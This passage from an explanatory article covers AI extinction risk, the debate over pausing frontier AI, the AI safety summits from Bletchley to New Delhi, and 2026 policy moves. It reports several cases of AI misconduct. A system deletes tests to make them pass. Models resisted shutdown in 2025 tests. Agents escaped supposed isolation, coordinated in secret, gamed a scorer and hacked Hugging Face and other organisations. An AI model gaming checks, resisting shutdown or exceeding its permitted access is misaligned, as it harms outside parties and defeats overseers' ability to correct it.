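# Extinction risk from AI in academic and policy debate, and the dispute over pausing frontier AI development

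## What extinction risk from AI means, and what it would mean to pause

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human being. At the start of December 2026, some of the people building the technology were asking for limits on it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for laws to slow development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and postponed his company's next big training run. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit, which could rise over time, on how far AI may surpass people. Some American legislators wanted to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the most powerful kind of AI, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely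 to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow down. President Donald Trump said on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported. On 14 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had responded to the companies' first calls for a slowdown by warning against fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

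### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction risk covers only the first of these. An AI-designed virus that killed everybody would cause extinction. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow might kill far fewer people, but it would still be an existential catastrophe because no later generation could escape it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential catastrophes, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses.

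Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The agents acted against human wishes, but people could still intervene, and in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A similar episode would be loss of control if people could not intervene, for instance because the agents had copied themselves on to machines that nobody could find.

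A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The frontier moves over time, so GPT-4, which was on it in early 2023, is now far behind it. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and they usually choose training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The Sanders–Casar bill covers systems whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure that the head of a new federal department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to do 10<sup>25</sup>.

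Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI system to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the system might delete the tests. It would have followed her request literally without doing what she wanted. The worry about extinction is that the same kind of gap between request and intent could occur in systems with far more power to act.

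Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. As of 2026, however, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), takes its name from this looser usage. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as AI that either surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The ban could therefore cover a sufficiently dangerous system even if it didn't surpass humans in most fields.

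Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. People can be more or less involved in the process. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the full version, a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance, as Lotz (2026) put it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

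### The argument for extinction risk

The basic argument has four premises.

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people, including at planning, persuasion and AI research.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from the goals that their makers meant them to have.
3. Such a system could resist correction, since a system that people switch off or retrain will not reach its present goals.
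4. People might not recover control, and the system's pursuit of its goals could then lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The case for expecting very capable systems rests partly on hardware. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at length, pointed out that brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second while computer chips run through billions of cycles, and that software, unlike a brain, can be copied. The mathematician I. J. Good had described a feedback effect in 1965, in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In 2023 some researchers dismissed the subject as science fiction because they were confident that no such machine would arrive soon. That disagreement is about dates, since a superintelligence built in 2060 would raise the same questions about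 goals and control, though with more time to answer them.

Other sceptics accept that powerful systems are coming but doubt that their goals will differ from what developers intend. In a 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued that developers' success in training language models to behave well, for example by refusing racist requests, suggests that alignment is going fairly well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes answered that such training may produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well towards the people who have power over it while having different goals. The system would behave well in either case, so more good behaviour cannot show which is true, and researchers would need some way of looking inside the model.

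Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and one of the best-known sceptics, argues that a superintelligent machine would not resist correction, because it would have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programmed one in. Proponents reply that a machine could resist without such a desire, because being turned off would stop it from finishing almost any task. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, some models disobeyed direct commands in order to prevent their shutdown or replacement. The tests are evidence that models can behave this way in some circumstances, but they do not show whether a model could succeed against operators who were watching for it.

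The leaders of the AI companies disagree about whether people could keep or regain control. Amodei expects carefully built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless ones, and thinks that good choices can make the risks very small. OpenAI's leaders are less sure, and write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. In an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people staying in charge of something a thousand times smarter than they are. This concern does not depend on the system having the wrong goals, so someone persuaded by Belrose about alignment could still share it.

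Trump rejects the conclusion but doesn't say which premise he thinks is false. In September he told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

Because the argument depends on every premise being true, modest differences in confidence about each one produce large differences in confidence about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure falls to about 6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out disasters that do not require every premise to be true, such as one caused by a terrorist with an obedient AI system and a laboratory.

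### Size, attention and action

People who argue about extinction risk often conflate three questions: how large the risk is, how much attention it deserves, and what anyone should do about it. Surveys that ask researchers for a probability help answer only the first. How much attention the risk deserves also depends on whether effort can reduce it and what other work that effort would displace. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might justify a large research programme if research could lower it.

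In *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten summarising the 2023 debate, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. He also thought that a world without AI would more likely than not end in ruin or steep decline within a century, through engineered diseases or political and economic decay. He therefore favoured short, well-chosen pauses and had doubts about a long one. Someone who shares his 20 per cent estimate but is less pessimistic about a world without AI has reason to accept a much longer pause.

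Governments also separate the size of the risk from the question of whether to slow down, intentionally or not. On 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement acknowledges the risk without committing either country to slower development. In September, Trump made two separate arguments when he spoke about putting brakes on AI. He likened the fears to a "hoax", which is a claim about the size of the risk, and he said that the United States was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Someone could accept the second argument and still think the risk is enormous.

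The questions are partly connected, though. Amodei objects to treating AI development as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments oversee them. If he is right, an estimate of the risk is incomplete without assumptions about what developers and governments will do.

### Five positions on pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Alexander summed up the debate later that year and found that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed on what "pause" meant. He sorted their views into five positions.

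Under a *simple pause*, which is what the letter requested, companies stop for six months or another set period and may resume when it ends. The organisers of the debate could not find anyone to defend it. Many participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway. A fixed pause also creates an overhang of unused computing power and know-how, which allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. The developers that care most about safety are the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the rest.

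A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and lasts only as long as the lead over less careful rivals. In Alexander's example, if China is two years behind, the West should pause for slightly under two years. The leading company could do this alone, by using its lead to work on safety. But perhaps nobody will know when the dangerous moment has come or how long the lead is. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, one company acting alone could pause for a few months, and all the American companies together for perhaps a year.

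Under a *regulatory pause*, work on frontier models stops until a government has set up an agency to supervise them. David Manheim, another participant, envisioned an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small models quickly and examine the largest closely. Alexander expected such an agency to be overcautious and to slow progress enormously, which he thought acceptable if the danger is extinction. The approach fails if an AI system can deceive its examiners or is too dangerous to test.

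That fear leads to the *total stop*, which has no planned end. Alexander doubted that it could last more than a few decades, because training methods become more efficient and chips improve, so a ban that begins with supercomputers would eventually have to cover laptops. The last position is *no pause*. Belrose defended it, arguing that development should continue at its current rate because stopping would do more harm than good.

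### Halt, pause and pacing

The proposals of 2026 do not all fit Alexander's scheme, which has no place for slowing down without stopping. Three terms cover them.

| | What stops | Who has to comply | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training of more capable models | Everyone under the law or treaty | No fixed end, or a distant one | A change in the law |
| Pause | Training of more capable models | One developer, or all | Weeks to a few years | A date, a shrinking lead, or finished safety rules |
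| Pacing | Nothing outright; each gain in capability waits for safety work | One developer by choice, or all by law | Each wait is short; the system of waits is open-ended | Proof of adequate safeguards, or the end of a set wait |

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a pause with a halt. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This is a regulatory pause in Alexander's sense. It has no fixed end date, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. The bill's ban on superintelligence is a halt, which would remain after the pause ended.

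The companies are asking for pacing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" and instead wants the law to require, among other things, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's own delay is a pause for one model, whose pretraining, the initial stage of training, was moved from November to January, but the company as a whole is pacing, since it kept small-scale research going.

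A temporary pause or a pacing rule can also turn into a permanent halt. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause might never end, and pointed to moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. A pacing rule that bars any model from passing a threshold without adequate safeguards becomes a halt if nobody ever works out what adequate safeguards are.

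## How extinction risk rose, fell and returned on government agendas, 2023 to 2026

### The letter and the Statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people signed its request for a six-month pause on developing any system more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody would defend that request in the 2023 debate. The signatories feared machine-made propaganda, extreme automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control across society. They also wanted measures that would outlast the pause, including independent audits before training runs, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. The institute suggested measuring a system's power by its training compute, as the Sanders–Casar bill does now.

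The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's taskforce on frontier models. Its critics had incompatible objections. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, thought the letter amplified a science-fiction scenario and drew attention away from present problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause would help. No company paused, and a year later the institute observed that developers had instead spent heavily on infrastructure for still larger models.

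On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence in the hope that more people could agree on it than on a long letter. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

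They could all sign partly because the Statement called for no specific action. Altman signed it within weeks of criticising the letter, and OpenAI went on building larger models. Some sceptics suspected a public relations motive, since a company gains if people believe its products are more advanced than they are. Others, including Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to concentrate on harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

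Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the Statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Five months later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Three more summits followed, each with a different host and a different name.

| Summit | Final text on catastrophic harm and loss of control | Main commitments | Who did not sign |
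|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control" | Shared research on the risks; national policies based on risk; another meeting in 2024 | No refusals; the United States and China both joined |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders' text: neither. Ministers' text: "severe risks" from models that evade human oversight | Thresholds for severe risk; cooperation between AI safety institutes | China is on neither list of signatories |
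| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | No measures on either; a brief allusion to the aims of Bletchley | Non-binding promises, such as studying AI's environmental impact | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Neither | Voluntary frameworks on access, skills, science and energy use | None of the main AI powers; the United States, Britain and China all endorsed it |

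Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and said that developers did not fully understand these models' capabilities. The UK government told Parliament in a written statement that summit participants had found the dangers of misuse, loss of control, and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

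The governments in effect adopted a milder version of the Statement's concern and ignored the letter's remedy. Their declaration does not use the word "extinction" or suggest that companies should slow down. They agreed to consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and promised to gather evidence, develop tests and support an international network of researchers.

The summit did lead to some lasting work, which the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. A panel of scientists began writing the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. Companies also gained a place to present their plans for keeping models safe and a chance to improve on one another's plans.

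At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a short declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that describes loss of control more exactly than any other summit text. The ministers recognised that a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks. They said a model might evade oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval.

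The ministers also hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France, on how capable a model would have to be to pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the same date. Ten countries agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*. A rule that pauses development at a dangerous level of capability needs a definition of that level, which governments would have had if the ministers had finished their thresholds.

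### Paris and the turn to opportunity

In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit and four months before Donald Trump's election, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the French government had already given misuse and loss of control a lower priority. The government renamed the next summit the AI Action Summit. "Action" meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

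The scientists had finished the International AI Safety Report in time for the Paris summit, but the organisers put the discussion of it in a back room. The companies that had promised safety frameworks had no slot on the programme to report on them, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Some participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Ó hÉigeartaigh also remembered hearing that dismissal from the opening address onwards. Both accounts come from people who considered the summit a failure, though they agree on the main facts. Ó hÉigeartaigh added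 that speakers said little about AI's current harms either.

Sixty governments, including China's, signed the final statement, according to the Law Gazette. Its full title was *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. A note at the top of Digital Watch's copy (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

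Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said that ministers agreed with much of the statement but found too little in it about global governance and the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it difficult to tell what the government disagreed with. Perhaps Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States.

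The American government gave no reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned against excessively cautious regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the Americans had earlier insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, also reports those objections. The final text did mention AI's energy use, so the Americans had not got everything they wanted. Many people at the summit suspected that the language about diversity and inclusion had also put the Americans off.

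Other governments changed their vocabulary during 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, saw the same change at the June summit of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. The G7 had earlier drawn up a voluntary code of conduct for the leading AI developers, but in Alberta its leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity", with a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help smaller firms adopt it. Britain and Canada separately agreed that their safety institutes would work together.

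When the summit series reached New Delhi in February 2026, the final text no longer mentioned catastrophic harm or loss of control. The relevant passage in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by India's embassy in Belgrade, recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reported that companies and governments also agreed to work on better tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures.

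Of the 29 participants at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also appear on the embassy's list of signatories. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements, the embassy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. That is about three times as many governments and organisations as endorsed the Bletchley text. The New Delhi text was easy to endorse because it was not binding and avoided the subjects that had divided the signatories in Paris.

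### Whether governments had marginalised the subject

Some people wanted this outcome, including MacCarthy (2025), who in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* saw the Paris summit as a chance to "marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI" for good. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who took part in the summit week, described a major shift from risk and safety to opportunity. The summits did marginalise these risks. The Paris organisers moved the scientific report to the margins of the event, and the host's declaration at the summit a year later did not mention the dangers that governments had called urgent at Bletchley.

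That description is less accurate for governments. In the same month that Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was on record as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must do everything possible to avoid it. China had set up an AI safety association with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and its experts went to Paris to ask for cooperation on the risks. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept studying whether people could control advanced models. By late 2026 its annual budget was about eight times that of its American equivalent, which received roughly $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

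The word also suggests that extinction risk had stood higher on government agendas than it ever did. The scientists and company heads who signed the Statement had named extinction, but the governments at Bletchley and Seoul never did. After 2024, those governments dropped a commitment to study catastrophic harm and loss of control, and to decide together which capabilities would be too dangerous. They had never had a plan to slow development.

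### The Hugging Face incident

In his commentary on Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident involving a powerful future model might bring the risks back to governments' attention. Such an incident occurred 17 months later, in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, with about 1,200 of them running in what it believed was isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

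METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Its researchers thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored the test worked, rather than to find the answers. Like the AI system that deleted a programmer's tests, the agents targeted the means of measuring success, but they also damaged an outside company in the process.

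The incident fell short of loss of control, but OpenAI did not discover the attack until a week after it ended, so it could not have corrected the agents while the attack was under way. In Seoul, ministers had listed the evasion of safeguards among the severe risks and had asked for more evidence about systems that act by themselves. The attack gave governments an example of what they had discussed there and some of the evidence they had requested.

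On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. By 9 September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

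None of this shows that AI could kill everyone. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days because the agents were either clumsy or indifferent to discovery. But the incident weakened the claim that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes belonged to fiction, which the organisers in Paris and critics of the 2023 letter had relied on.

### The warnings and promises of September

Researchers and company heads used the attention to make a larger argument. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid form of recursive self-improvement. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations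 assume that a trend continues, and research may include steps that a trend in easier tasks does not capture.

Hinton and Bengio had already expressed their concern by signing the Statement in 2023, but they now gave governments a mechanism to watch and an approximate date. Governments can do little with a general warning about extinction, but they can ask a company how much of its research its own models do.

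On 23 September Altman and Amodei, the heads of two American AI companies, briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow its pace, and Altman had agreed. In Paris, nineteen months before the briefing, American officials had reportedly tried to keep both existential risk and the United Nations out of a non-binding statement.

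The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, as Forbes reported in *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

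The reported terms do not limit training or set a level of capability at which a company must stop. External auditors could still help, and might have discovered sooner that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other. How much they would help depends largely on whether they can see internal systems or only paperwork, and on what happens when they find something wrong. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to the president, who had said three days earlier that he would not slow AI down.

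### October and November

Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The next day the New York City Council heard evidence on AI risk from the laboratories and from people who had recently left them. By the end of November the American testing institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The United States and China had also agreed to a dialogue on AI.

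Britain used stronger language. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute's staff believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They thought that self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They also found "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times quoted this passage in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

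The first claim is a forecast, which the institute considered very uncertain. The last describes the state of the research and holds even if capabilities grow slowly. If nobody can show that today's methods will work on much stronger models, a developer that builds one is relying on the hope that they will, or on methods that nobody has invented yet.

Burnham took the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November and told them that the world was approaching a tipping point. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four guardrails for it:

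1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. His government's latest budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill he promised would toughen the rules for essential services such as energy and water, which could be targets of AI-assisted attacks, and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is narrower than his speech, as it does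 not regulate the training of frontier models. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a comprehensive AI bill.

Some of the urgency came from the misuse of AI rather than loss of control. A cyberattack had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said that its speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible. He added that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, so the rise could reflect more attacks or more victims checking for AI involvement. Criminals who use AI in this way are directing systems that obey them, so a government could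 stop them all without learning how to control a superintelligence.

The Manchester Compact would restore much of what governments had promised at Bletchley and name recursive self-improvement as a concern. As Downing Street described it, the compact would not slow development. Its first guardrail could imply a limit, because taken literally it would require governments to forbid any system that people could not reliably correct, but Burnham proposed no test for identifying such systems. The institute planned to publish international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The leaders will not gather in Manchester until 27 November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. He will also need the agreement of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

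## Why governments and academics set the subject aside

Commentators have proposed six main causes of the decline. Several probably contributed, but some fit the timing much better than others. France gave loss of control a lower priority before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so his victory cannot have started the decline. Governments returned to the subject in the second half of 2026, while Trump was still president and still opposed to slowing AI development.

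### Growth and the race with China

A government that expects AI to make its country richer and better armed has a reason to avoid rules that might hold back its companies, especially if it thinks a rival won't adopt the same rules. The United States has most of the leading companies, so its preferences strongly influence international talks.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, considers Trump's return to office a major factor in that retreat. Biden's administration had led much of the earlier cooperation. The G7's code of conduct drew heavily on promises that AI companies had made to the Biden White House, and Biden had agreed with Xi Jinping to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. Under Trump, this work stalled or lost priority. Kraus adds that foreign leaders who wanted to ease their other disputes with Trump may have hesitated to press him on AI.

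Members of Congress also talk about AI largely in terms of China. *What Washington says about AGI*, a blogger's informal survey from January 2026, used one AI model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, seriously. Most members who discussed AI brought up China. The blogger admits the scores are noisy, and the first model found nothing substantial from 151 members.

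The change of president explains why the decline sped up in 2025, but not why it began. Kraus notes that in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. France had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. Rivalry with China also predates Trump's second term, and it did not ease in 2026, when the subject returned.

Legislators focused on rivalry with China sometimes worry about control of AI too. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether authoritarian states might lose control of their own systems. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may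 feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

### Lobbying and the fight over state laws

Companies that expect a rule to cost them money try to stop or weaken it. France is the clearest case. The French AI company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs. O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. France turned against the rules later that year. Kraus thinks O's connection to Macron helps explain the reversal, though Macron had supported startups since 2017 and may not have needed much persuading.

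The main American fight was over SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk, describes the bill as aimed largely at that risk.

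OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, after winning some amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection could equally support a broader bill, so it is hard to tell how much the companies influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower and weaker law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

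Politicians in Washington debated whether states should be able to pass such laws at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Even Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who had signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024, supported a federal moratorium, according to Kraus. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to revive it in the annual defence bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

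The Senate vote is good evidence that the industry did not control Congress, but only weak evidence that senators feared extinction, since many of the objections were about state laws that protect children or stop people from using AI to copy a singer's voice.

Campaign money came too late to have caused the decline. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes new super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that aim to elect legislators who oppose AI regulation. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, with more than $100 million. It may have made legislators more cautious afterwards.

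Vice-President Vance suggested in Paris that large companies ask for safety regulation to keep out smaller rivals. If so, their lobbying should have kept the subject under discussion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all opposed the relevant regulations, in public and in private. The records of SB 1047 and the AI Act mostly support him. By September 2026, however, OpenAI was asking Congress for national safety regulation, citing "a new chapter in AI capabilities", as Semafor reported.

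### Science fiction, effective altruism and discourse impairment

Three years before David Krueger suggested the one-sentence Statement, he and Andrew Critch had considered how discussion of the subject might break down. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called this "discourse impairment". They meant that people and institutions fail to assess and address existential risks from AI together because they have trouble communicating about them. They described four forms:

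1. *Alarmism.* Advocates raise too many concerns that turn out to be unreasonable, and people stop listening, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.
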